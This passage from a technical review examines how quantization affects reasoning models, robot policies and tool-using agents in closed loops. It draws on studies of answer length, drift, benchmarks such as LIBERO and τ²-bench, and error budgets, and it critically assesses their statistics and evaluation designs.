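| 4-bit round-to-nearest | −11.3 / +42.5% | +0.8 / +43.0% |
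| 4-bit AWQ | +0.7 / +8.2% | −0.7 / +14.4% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | −0.9 / +12.0% | −0.2 / +3.7% |
| 3-bit AWQ | −26.8 / +276.1% | −6.4 / +32.8% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | −5.4 / +48.7% | −0.1 / +19.0% |

With round-to-nearest, the larger model was as accurate as the original but needed 43% more tokens. Extra tokens can cancel the speed gained from quantization:

relative running time = (1 + increase in length) / speed-up per token

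If a model produces tokens 1.3 times as fast but its answer is 43% longer, the answer takes 10% more time. In one test, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at full precision and 292 seconds at 4 bits.

The smaller changes in the table are uncertain. Lian and colleagues used 100 questions from each of five tests and 30 from the sixth. If 10% of answers flipped, chance could move average accuracy by about 3 points either way. Much of the 8.2% increase for 4-bit AWQ also came from one programming test, where reasoning grew by 36%. Lian and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where loops are most common. Liu and colleagues used 0.6, which may help explain why they saw little change in length at 4 bits. Both groups found longer answers at 3 bits.

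When Lian and colleagues calibrated 3-bit GPTQ on Wikipedia text, Qwen3-4B scored 28% and used about 30,000 tokens per problem. When they calibrated it on mathematical reasoning written by the original model, Qwen3-4B scored 65% and used about 12,000. During use, a reasoning model's input is mostly its own earlier reasoning, so Wikipedia is a poor sample of what it will process.

### Right answers that the model abandons

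Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, examined what goes wrong inside these longer answers. On 500 mathematics problems, 3-bit AWQ lowered a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised the average length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The original made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer before abandoning it. The 3-bit model made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. (GPT-5 sorted the errors, after the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels over 95% of the time.)

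Lotfi and colleagues then compared the two models' next-token probabilities after identical text, so that earlier mistakes could not affect the comparison. The KL divergence was highest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at mathematical symbols. It was also highest where the original model was most uncertain, as expected from the margin account of answer flips. A word like "Wait" can open a new line of reasoning, so a small change in its probability can change the rest of the response.

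To test this explanation, the researchers made 50 such words less probable. The 3-bit model's accuracy rose to 61.2%, its answers became 45% shorter, and it abandoned only 58 right answers. Making the words more probable had the opposite effect. These results are good evidence that hesitation causes some of the errors, although the researchers chose the adjustment strength that worked best for each configuration. Making the words less probable also shortened the original model's answers and slightly improved its average accuracy, so quantization had worsened an existing weakness.

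Some models rarely finish their reasoning when quantized to 2 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their 2-bit GPTQ versions. In the table, "finished" is the share of problems on which the 2-bit model finished reasoning.

| Test | 32B original | 32B at 2 bits | Finished | 8B original | 8B at 2 bits | Finished |
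|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| Common sense (WinoGrande) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 98.0% | 81.3% | 52.4% | 32.0% |
| Harder mathematics | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The same 2-bit model could be nearly as good as the original on one test and far worse on another. The 32-billion-weight model also lost 11 points on common sense even though it finished almost every answer, so endless reasoning cannot explain that loss.

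In some runs the smaller model looped before reaching an answer, and in others it reached an answer but kept checking it. Alimaskina and colleagues added a program that detected repetition, then returned the earlier answer if there was one and otherwise started again with the original model. This raised the smaller model's score on the harder mathematics from 17.2% to 74.2%, though part of that gain came from the original model's answers.

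A strict token limit can hide these failures. On difficult science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made the original 32-billion-weight model more accurate. The 2-bit version produced much longer answers but gained almost no accuracy. A test limited to 4,000 tokens would have underestimated both the difference in accuracy and the number of extra tokens the 2-bit version used.

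Whether low precision causes runaway answers can depend on the method used. *STEPQuant* (2026) tests models that carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, so rounding errors in the memory can affect every later step. Simple 4-bit rounding of this memory made a Kimi model write over 63,000 tokens per competition problem, close to the limit of 65,536, with almost no correct answers. The paper's own 4-bit method kept answers about as long as the original model's and preserved accuracy.

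A model's answers can also get worse while staying close to their normal length. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, 3-bit AWQ lowered the average accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 61.3% to 46.8%, but made its answers only about 5% longer.

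## Compressed robot policies in rollouts

Robots can show directly whether compression errors grow in a closed loop, because every movement changes the next camera image. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually build one from a language model that can process images and an action head, a second network that turns the language model's output into movements. Roboticists call any model that chooses actions a policy.

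Most VLA models generate several movements at once, and the robot carries them out before the model receives new images. π0.5, a widely used open model with 3.4 billion weights, starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of 10 movements.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-plus

Papers on compressed vision-language-action (VLA) models mostly report results on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The tasks form four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Long tasks can take up to 520 steps. Each rollout either succeeds or fails, and uncompressed models now succeed in 93–98% of them, so it is hard to tell good policies apart by their LIBERO scores.

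LIBERO-plus alters the same tasks along seven axes: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. Each change comes in five levels of difficulty. Original models also do worse on the altered tasks, so the relevant measure is how much more the compressed policy's performance drops.

### The LoopQ benchmark

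*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compares quantization methods on four VLA models, using over 180,000 rollouts. Within each comparison, the original and compressed policies had the same trained weights and ran on the same engine, the software that runs the model. All the methods tested on a given model compressed the same layers.

Three of the methods (round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ) were generic, and the other two were designed for VLA models. QuantVLA combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. ActQuant, which Akbari, Akbari and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, gives more bits to the parts of the network that matter most for predicting actions.

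The table shows the results at 4 bits. The "Original" column gives success rates on LIBERO and then LIBERO-plus, and the other columns give the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Round-to-nearest | AWQ | GPTQ | VLA method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% / 86.6% | +0.4 / +0.2 | +0.5 / −0.1 | +0.6 / −0.2 | ActQuant: −0.4 / −2.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% / 73.0% | +0.1 / −0.6 | −0.3 / −1.3 | +0.6 / +0.1 | ActQuant: −1.3 / −4.9 |
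| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% / 78.2% | +0.1 / 0.0 | −0.3 / +0.2 | +0.3 / −0.6 | QuantVLA: −0.2 / −4.2 |
| UniVLA | 92.7% / 52.5% | −0.6 / −2.0 | −0.7 / −4.3 | +1.5 / −1.5 | – |

Four-bit quantization does little apparent harm on LIBERO, but larger losses can appear on altered tasks. QuantVLA lost 0.2 points on LIBERO and 4.2 on LIBERO-plus. The generic methods caused no measurable additional loss on three of the four models, even on the altered tasks. The test was large enough to detect most losses above about 2 points. At 8 bits, round-to-nearest did no measurable harm to any model.

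The VLA methods, ActQuant and QuantVLA, scored worse than plain rounding at 4 bits, but they ran with 8-bit activations while the generic methods in the table kept theirs at 16 bits. Bukhari and colleagues made a closer comparison at 3 bits on π0.5, where round-to-nearest also used 8-bit activations. Round-to-nearest lost 4.8 points on LIBERO-plus and ActQuant lost 5.3, a difference well within chance. ActQuant's more elaborate choice of bits therefore brought no visible benefit there, but the lower-precision activations may explain some of the VLA methods' loss at 4 bits.

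The losses grew with the size of the change. At the mildest level of LIBERO-plus, QuantVLA succeeded slightly more often than the original (88.8% against 87.0%). At the most severe level, it succeeded in 43.8% of rollouts, against 56.2% for the original. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a small error can change a decision when the policy is already uncertain, much as it can flip nearly tied answers in language models.

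Compression does not always hurt the longest tasks most, as would be expected if errors simply built up over time. With ActQuant at 3 bits, π0.5's success on the Long suite of ordinary LIBERO fell from 93.8% to 87.0%, while no other suite lost more than 2 points. On LIBERO-plus, however, QuantVLA lost 12.3 points on the Goal suite and 4.5 on Object, but nothing on Long.

UniVLA was the only model that generic 4-bit methods damaged. Unlike the others, it chooses discrete tokens one at a time instead of outputting continuous movements. This might explain the damage, since a small error can change which token is chosen but may only slightly alter a continuous movement, though one model is too few to tell. Before compression, UniVLA succeeded on only 5% of tasks with a changed camera viewpoint, so those tasks could hardly reveal further damage.

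### Action error on recorded frames

Rollouts are slow, so developers often use an open-loop test first. They show both policies the same recorded camera frames and compare the actions:

action error = size of (compressed action − original action) / size of original action

On π0.5, this error ranged from about 0.2% for 8-bit round-to-nearest to 3.6% for 4-bit AWQ, but the difference had no visible effect on success. ActQuant at 4 bits had about the same error as AWQ (3.3%), yet it lost 2.3 points on LIBERO-plus, while AWQ lost almost nothing.

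Bukhari and colleagues' figures support the claim that action error is a poor predictor of failures when the errors are small. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that action error cannot predict failures, because two large errors went with real losses of robustness. QuantVLA's error on GR00T was 15%, at least nine times that of any generic 4-bit method, and QuantVLA was the only method that clearly lost robustness on that model. Its action error would have been a useful warning, because its success on LIBERO had barely changed. On π0.5, ActQuant at 3 bits had an error of 8.8%, and its robustness fell by 5.3 points.

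At very low precision, ranking methods by action error can even give the same order as ranking them by success rate. Akbari and colleagues compared two ways of distributing an average of 2.5 bits per weight in π0.5. The one with 31% less squared action error succeeded in 86.0% of rollouts, compared with 83.1% for the other.

### One frame and one engine

In one run of the benchmark, 4-bit AWQ scored only 84.4% on the Goal suite, although its action error had not indicated a problem. A single camera frame had produced an activation larger than a 16-bit number can hold. The overflow crashed the program, and Bukhari and colleagues counted the remaining 68 rollouts as failures. AWQ succeeded in 97.7% of the 432 rollouts that ran.

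They suspect AWQ's rescaling step, which divides inputs by a factor and so enlarges them when that factor is below one. When they replayed the frame, only AWQ failed, and it failed in every version of the low-level code they tried.

AWQ completed its other two sets of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts on π0.5 without crashing. A rollout test can therefore miss such a failure too, because the failure appears only if the policy reaches the frame that triggers it. Once testers have found such a frame, they can replay it as an open-loop check on every later version, which takes little compute.

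The choice of engine also changed the results. The same uncompressed π0.5 file scored 86.6% on LIBERO-plus with the benchmark's own engine and 82.9% with ActQuant's. On LIBERO, it scored 96.5% and 97.0%, respectively. About half of the 3.7-point gap on LIBERO-plus may come from the random noise that π0.5 turns into movements. The benchmark's engine draws new noise for each plan, while ActQuant's always reuses the same noise, so an uncertain policy may keep repeating an action that doesn't work. The rest may come from differences in how the engines prepare images and text, but neither effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

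An engine effect this large could easily be mistaken for compression damage. ActQuant at 4 bits scored 80.7% on LIBERO-plus, 2.3 points below the original on the same engine, but it would appear to have lost 5.9 points if compared with the original on the other engine. Hardware affected success less. When Bukhari and colleagues repeated a smaller set of tasks on three types of processor, 90–99% of the outcomes agreed.

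### Errors that the calibration data do not reveal

Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, studied policies with 2-bit weights in every layer, including the action head. They argue that such policies fail because engineers calibrate them on human demonstrations, and the compressed policy soon reaches situations that the demonstrations do not contain. Their remedy is closed-loop calibration. (The full system is also called LoopQ but has no connection with the benchmark.)

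A part of a network with only two inputs shows how an error can stay hidden. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and rounding the weights changes the output by

error = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂

Methods such as GPTQ try to keep the average squared error on the calibration data small. That average is

Δw₁² × average(x₁²) + 2Δw₁Δw₂ × average(x₁x₂) + Δw₂² × average(x₂²)

If x₂ is zero throughout the demonstrations, the last two terms vanish. A large error in w₂ then has no effect on the output for those demonstrations, so the method can round w₂ very coarsely to keep w₁ accurate. Suppose Δw₁ = 0.01 and Δw₂ = 0.40.

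| Situation | x₁ | x₂ | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Slightly off the path | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Further off the path | 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

In a fixed test drawn from the demonstrations, the error stays at 0.01. But a robot that moves slightly differently from the demonstrations can reach the second situation, where the larger error may push it towards the third. In one rollout, an uncompressed policy opened the middle drawer after planning 19 times. A 2-bit version started from the same position but reached for the upper drawer and stalled.

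Chen and colleagues measured how much the inputs to each layer shifted between calibration and use. They divided the shift among three sources: changes in lighting and colour, changes in viewpoint, and situations that the 2-bit policy brought about. The situations brought about by the policy accounted for 45% of the shift in the language model, 51% in the vision encoder, 48–57% in the attention layers of the action head, and up to 83% in the action head's other layers.

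These shares are relative to the three chosen sources, so choosing different visual changes would alter them. Quantization may not account for all of the policy's share, because an uncompressed policy also strays from human demonstrations.

Closed-loop calibration starts with an ordinary 2-bit policy. Engineers run it 256 times, save one situation from each rollout, and add these situations and recoloured and cropped demonstration frames to the calibration data. They then quantize the original unquantized policy again. Unlike DAgger, this method needs no new expert actions or retraining.

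The new calibration reduced error in 427 of 432 layers in situations the policy itself reached. In the action head, each 1% of extra error on the demonstrations came with a reduction of about 4.6% in those situations. So the compressed policy that is most accurate on recorded frames may not be the most accurate in use.

The effect on success was smaller. The table compares closed-loop calibration with QTIP, which stores weights in the same format and was the best existing 2-bit method in the study. The last row adds a short round of training that brings the information reaching the action head closer to that in the original model. The LIBERO-plus tasks here cover only changed viewpoints and starting positions, so the scores cannot be compared with those in the LoopQ benchmark.

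| Version | π0.5, LIBERO | π0.5, LIBERO-plus | GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4% | 76.5% | 61.8% |
| QTIP, 2 bits | 97.6% | 72.6% | 55.9% |
| Closed-loop calibration, 2 bits | 98.1% | 73.4% | 57.5% |
| Closed-loop calibration and training, 2 bits | 97.6% | 74.9% | 60.4% |

Calibration alone added 0.8 and 1.6 points on LIBERO-plus. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks three times each and averaged the results. If two versions differed on 10% of tasks in a single run, chance could produce a difference of about 2 points, so these gains are uncertain even after averaging.

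Their other experiments make it hard to attribute the gain to the situations the policy reached in its own rollouts. Adding only those situations to the demonstrations lowered GR00T's success from 55.9% to 54.8%, and adding only the recoloured and cropped frames lowered it to 55.4%. Success rose only when they added both. A second round of rollouts and calibration lowered it from 57.5% to 56.7%. On SimplerEnv Bridge, another set of simulated tasks, the original GR00T succeeded in 507 of 840 rollouts, compared with 514 for the 2-bit version with ordinary calibration and 512 with closed-loop calibration. Compression had therefore caused no loss on these tasks for closed-loop calibration to repair.

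The method looks more useful at 1 bit. On ordinary LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 65.6% of rollouts with QTIP, 73.9% with closed-loop calibration and 80.0% with the extra training.

Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm. The tasks were to stack a cup on a roll of tape, put a lemon in a bin with a lid, and move a cube and an apple from a cluttered table into a box. The original model succeeded in 59 of 75 trials, their 2-bit version in 58, QTIP in 49, and QuIP#, another 2-bit method, in 31. With so few trials, the true difference between the original and their version could be over 10 percentage points in either direction. Their version had also received the extra training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of calibration alone.

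### Asking the original at every step

Akbari and colleagues tested whether a compressed policy's choices get worse during a rollout. They let the compressed policy control the robot and recorded what the original policy would have done in each situation the robot reached. They tested two policies quantized to 2.5 bits per weight on LIBERO's Goal suite. The policy quantized with ActQuant succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, and the one quantized with round-to-nearest succeeded in 6.

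The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the compressed policy's action and the original's. At each planning step, the policy receives new images and plans its next movements.

| Planning steps | ActQuant | Round-to-nearest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.076 | 0.086 | 1.13 |
| 11th to 20th | 0.102 | 0.147 | 1.44 |
| After the 30th | 0.116 | 0.131 | 1.12 |

Both policies moved further from the original's choices after the start, and the gap between them widened in the middle of the rollouts, which is consistent with drift. The late gap is a modest 12%, but that row includes only rollouts that were still running. Because the policies finished or failed at different times, the remaining rollouts may differ in kind between the two policies.

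The rise could be due to drift, or the middle of a task may be harder, for example because the arm has to grip something. To tell which, testers could also measure the difference at the same stage of the original policy's rollouts. If it rose just as much there, the cause would be the stage of the task.

The average deviations also seem too close to explain the difference in success rates. Round-to-nearest deviated at most 44% more, yet it succeeded less than a sixth as often. A few large errors at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes, could make a rollout fail without raising the average much.

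### The same success rate with more steps

A policy can also make errors and correct them, which keeps the success rate high but takes time. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DyQ-VLA*, counted the steps in successful LIBERO rollouts with π0.5. The original averaged 160 steps and had a success rate of 97.0%, while a 4-bit ActQuant version averaged 191 steps and had a success rate of 96.5%.

Extra steps can cancel the time saved on each step, just as longer answers can for quantized reasoning models. ActQuant's version computed each step 1.10 times as fast as the original but took 191.2 steps instead of 159.7, so the whole task needed about 9% more computing time (1.10 × 159.7 / 191.2 = 0.92 times the original speed).

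Zheng and colleagues also studied how errors develop, by injecting errors of equal size at a fixed step and repeating the rollout many times. They measured how strongly the policy's next actions changed:

sensitivity = change in the next planned actions / size of the injected error

Errors in the position of the arm's tip varied widely around a stable centre. Errors in its rotation varied less but drifted steadily in one direction. Quantization spread the position errors further and made the policy react more strongly to them, but changed the rotation errors little. In their conclusion, Zheng and colleagues attribute the rotational drift to quantization, but in their own comparison the original policy already drifted.

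The DyQ-VLA method uses more precise activations at steps where the policy seems sensitive and corrects the estimated rotation error during the rollout. It succeeded in 97.8% of LIBERO rollouts and needed 150 steps, fewer than the original policy. On a real arm, it succeeded in 44 of 60 trials, and the original succeeded in 45.

Some of the paper's comparisons need caution because its scores for generic methods are far below those that others report. These are the published LIBERO success rates for π0.5.

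| Study | Bits per weight | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukhari and colleagues | 4 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Akbari and colleagues | 4 | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2, in every layer | 70.0% | 51.5% |
| Akbari and colleagues | 2, action head not quantized | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues got better results from GPTQ at 2 bits than Zheng and colleagues did at 4, so the low 4-bit scores probably come from a problem with the setup rather than with 4-bit weights. The 2-bit results also conflict. These gaps are much larger than most of the differences the papers report between methods, so comparisons within one setup are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers.

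### Failures that demonstrations cannot contain

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports another weakness of testing on recorded frames, found with uncompressed policies. Cowling trained several kinds of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using 12 to 200 human demonstrations. He measured the action error of 82 trained versions on 25 held-out demonstrations, this time against the human's actions, and compared it with the results of 930 rollouts on a real arm.

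Within each kind of policy, versions with lower error tended to succeed more often. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among versions trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success. Across kinds of policy, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

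In 96% of that policy's rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. No held-out demonstration could reveal this, because the human always moved the arm. Many demonstrations began with a pause, so a policy that stayed still got those frames right. After Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

The order is reversed partly because Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future than others. Cowling scored SmolVLA and π0.5 over the same span. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

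These results come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations. They still suggest an easy check for compressed policies, because testers can compare them with the original even where no demonstration exists. Cowling proposes showing a policy images of the arm at rest and measuring whether its planned actions would move the arm within a second. If the original's actions would move the arm and the compressed version's would not, testers have found the problem before running any rollouts.

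### Whether drift needs very low precision

Small errors would compound in a closed loop at any precision if nothing corrected them. The results for π0.5 show how much damage appears in practice. The first three rows come from the LoopQ benchmark, and the others come from Chen and colleagues' tests of QTIP, which used a smaller set of altered tasks.

| Weights | Change on LIBERO | Change on LIBERO-plus |
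|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 3 bits, with 8-bit activations | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| 2 bits in every layer | +1.2 | −3.9 |
| 1 bit in every layer | −30.8 | −36.6 |

At 8 and 4 bits, small errors did not grow into measurable failures over hundreds of steps of feedback, even on unfamiliar tasks. The policy's later actions must have corrected most of the errors that mattered, but at 1 bit they could not.

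Between these extremes, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much performance a policy loses. QTIP at 2 bits lost nothing on LIBERO, while success with ActQuant at 2 bits fell from 97.0% to 48.0%, even though Akbari and colleagues left the action head unquantized. UniVLA lost robustness at 4 bits with every generic method. Harder tasks can also expose damage at a precision that looks safe on LIBERO. ActQuant at 3 bits lost only 2.2 points on LIBERO, but on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, it succeeded in 41.3% of rollouts, compared with 49.0% for the original π0.5.

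A compressed policy could, however, score lower on LIBERO-plus without compounding errors, if it misreads an image from an unusual viewpoint and chooses badly from the first step. That would be an ordinary failure under distribution shift. The best evidence for drift is the widening mid-rollout gap at 2.5 bits and the large loss on LIBERO's longest tasks at 3 bits. Drift probably occurs at higher precision too, but in most of these models it seems too small, or too easy to correct, to cause many failures.

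Testers could check this more directly by having the original policy take over from the compressed one partway through a rollout, say after 100 steps. If the original succeeds less often than when it runs the first 100 steps itself, the compressed policy's earlier actions must have made the task harder. If it succeeds equally often, any loss when the compressed policy runs the whole rollout would come from its choices after step 100.

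## Compressed language-model agents

A language-model agent works in the same kind of loop as a robot, but it acts by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like look up an order or run a program. An agent can often retry a failed call, so an original and a compressed agent may complete the same number of tasks even if one of them makes many more mistakes.

### An early broad test

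*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared compressed versions of 15 models on 12 tasks covering tool use, planning, long inputs, and work in simulated environments such as text adventures and science experiments. Quantization to 4 bits lowered scores by 1–3% on tool use and planning, but by 10–15% in the simulated environments.

The tool-use and planning tests mostly score single steps or written plans, whereas the environments respond to each action. The larger loss in the environments therefore fits the idea that errors build up in a closed loop, though the environments may also just be harder. The test used only 270 environments, including 20 text adventures, so each game makes up 5% of the text-adventure score. The losses also depended on the compression method and the model's size. Models with 7 billion weights kept acceptable scores in the environments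 when compressed with AWQ or the pruning method of Sun and colleagues, but did much worse with the other methods. On some planning tasks, 4-bit quantization lowered a 3-billion-weight model's score by up to 50% but did not hurt a 32-billion-weight model.

Dong and colleagues also tested students of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The student with 7 billion weights scored 43.6% on tool use, compared with 70% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. On a set of planning games, the student made 1% of the possible progress and the ordinary model made 33%. The researchers suggest that the students learned little about tool use because the teacher had little training in it. DeepSeek-R1's developers wanted students that reason better, so these results are better evidence about skills that distillation left out than about how well a student can imitate a capable agent.

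### τ²-bench and its error budget

Later studies look at what happens during each rollout, and several use the same benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It contains customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. In the retail tasks, only the agent has tools, which it uses to read and change customers' orders. In the telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools for managing accounts, and the customer has 30 for operating a phone, such as one that switches off airplane mode. The agent cannot use the phone's tools, so it has to ask the customer to use them and then interpret the answer.

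A program scores the result at the end. For retail, it compares the final database with the one the correct actions would produce. For telecom, it checks conditions such as whether the phone has service. Neither check depends on how many mistakes the agent made along the way.

The benchmark has an error budget that ends a rollout after ten failed tool calls. A failed call might name a tool the agent does not have or a customer who is not in the database. An agent that makes nine failed tool calls and then solves the problem gets the same score as one that solves it without any.

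GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks when the benchmark came out. Some much smaller open models now solve over 95%, and AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford collection of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated. The simulated customer also adds uncertainty. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors at a rate of 16% in telecom (6% critical) and 40% in retail (12% critical).

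### Similar scores with more failed calls

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested quantized agents from the Gemma and Qwen families on the retail and telecom tasks. The tests covered ten combinations of model and task set, which the paper calls cells. Each version of a model attempted 114 tasks four times, for 456 rollouts per version. The simulated customer was always the same full-precision model, so only the agent's precision changed.

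In the table, "failed calls" means the share of the agent's calls that failed in the way typical of each task set. In the failed retail calls, the agent named a customer or order that was not in the database. In the failed telecom calls, it named a tool it did not have. Models whose names end in A4B or A3B are mixture-of-experts models.

| Tasks | Model | Score, original | Score, 4-bit | Failed calls, original | Failed calls, 4-bit |
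|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemma-4-31B | 47.5% | 52.1% | 1.78% | 2.19% |
| Retail | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8% | 47.6% | 4.18% | 5.65% |
| Retail | Qwen-3.6-27B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 1.70% | 1.58% |
| Retail | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 1.75% | 1.69% |
| Telecom | Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.51% | 38.26% |
| Telecom | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
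| Telecom | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% |

None of the ten changes in score was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and five were increases. Seven results were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction. The other three, all from Gemma models, were too imprecise to rule out a change of that size.

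The share of calls that failed rose significantly in two cells. For Qwen-3.5-27B the increase was small, from 0.26% to 1.21%. For Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks, the share nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. The 4-bit version also made more calls overall, so the number of calls to unavailable tools rose from 649 to 1,646. An 8-bit version made 554 such calls, so the increase appeared only between 8 and 4 bits.

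Nearly all of these calls named real tools on the customer's phone. For example, the agent tried to check the phone's network status itself instead of asking the customer to do it. The original and 4-bit versions misused mostly the same tools in similar proportions (a correlation of 0.97). Only 3 of the 4-bit version's 1,646 calls named a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies existing failures and creates almost no new ones. They explain this with the margin account, in which small errors mainly change decisions that were nearly tied. The count of new tool names is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because the customer has only 30 tools and the original model had already misused most of them. The similar proportions are better evidence. Neither measure would detect a new kind of failure outside the tool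 calls, such as giving the customer bad advice.

A model's error rate at full precision gives some warning of trouble after quantization, but it does not predict how much worse the 4-bit version will be. Qwen-3.6 hardly ever called unavailable tools at full precision, and quantization had little effect on it. But Gemma-4-26B-A4B began with almost the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B and showed no significant increase. A high rate at full precision is still a reason to test a model's 4-bit version carefully.

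### Do the errors build up?

If the 4-bit Gemma agent's errors made later errors more likely, its error rate might rise relative to the original model's as the conversation went on. Its rate was 1.3 to 2.0 times the original's in every part of the conversation, and both rates fell when the conversations were longest. These results show no sign that damage from compression grows with input length.

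One error could still lead to more over a few turns. In one rollout, the 4-bit agent tried to check the customer's SIM card with a tool it did not have, then repeated exactly the same call nine times until the error budget ran out. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a similar tendency in six much smaller models. When these models chose from a fixed set of actions, the average probability of making the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. It rose mainly because the model's input now included the text of the call, whether or not a message marked it as a failure. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism explains Gemma's repetitions.

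### Success under a smaller error budget

To see whether the ten-error budget was hiding damage, Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores for smaller budgets:

S(K) = rollouts that succeeded with at most K failed calls / all rollouts

If a 4-bit agent solves 70 of 100 tasks but makes three or more errors on 30 of those 70, then S(10) could be as high as 70% while S(2) is 40%. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks.

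| Failed calls allowed | Original's lead over the 4-bit version |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 16.7 points |

The original dropped about 10 points and the 4-bit version about 25 when the error budget was cut from ten to two. No other cell's gap widened by more than 0.2 points.

The wider gap is partly arithmetic, because any agent that makes more errors on tasks it eventually solves will lose more under a smaller budget. The calculation is still informative, because the extra errors could all have occurred in rollouts that were going to fail anyway. Some of them did, since the budget ran out in 46 of the 4-bit version's rollouts and 5 of the original's, a difference of 9 percentage points, but the final scores differed by only 1.3 points.

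Jang and colleagues calculated the result for a budget of two errors from existing logs, without rerunning the agents, and they describe a rerun as the decisive test. If the agents do not know the budget, they should behave the same way until it runs out, so a rerun would probably give a similar answer. But an agent told it could make only two errors might be more careful.

The larger limitation is that only one cell had both many errors at full precision and a big increase after quantization. The other nine cells support the explanation only by showing no hidden damage where quantization added few errors. The 4-bit methods also differed slightly between the Gemma and Qwen families, which may account for some of the difference in their results.

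### Recovery after an error

The final score might stay the same because the compressed agent recovers from errors as well as the original does. Jang and colleagues report that the original and quantized versions of Gemma-4-31B both recovered 55% of the time after at least one failed call. They conclude that quantization caused more failures but did not weaken the model's ability to recover from them.

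Equal recovery rates do not quite establish this, because they come from different groups of rollouts. Quantization added failed calls to rollouts that would otherwise have had none, and many of those rollouts probably involved easier tasks. If recovery on each task had stayed the same, adding easier tasks should have raised the average, so recovery may have weakened even though the rate stayed at 55%. But the 4-bit rollouts also contained more errors to recover from (an average of 3.64 per rollout, up from 1.45), which could have lowered the rate, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

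Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, shows how much the choice of prompt and evaluation design can affect results. Hu gave 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models 20 order-management tasks and made one tool call fail temporarily in each rollout, so the agent could succeed by retrying the same call. Hu used five prompts and tested recovery only on tasks that a model could solve without the injected failure.

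With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B could solve 19 tasks and the 4-bit version only 10. The comparison then depended on how Hu scored it:

| Way of scoring | Difference |
|---|---|
| Each version on the tasks it could solve | 4-bit version ahead by 17.5 points |
| Both versions on the 9 tasks that both could solve | No difference |
| All 20 tasks, with unsolved tasks counted as failures | 8-bit version ahead by 28.3 points |
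| All 20 tasks, accepting only answers in the required format | 4-bit version ahead by 15.0 points |

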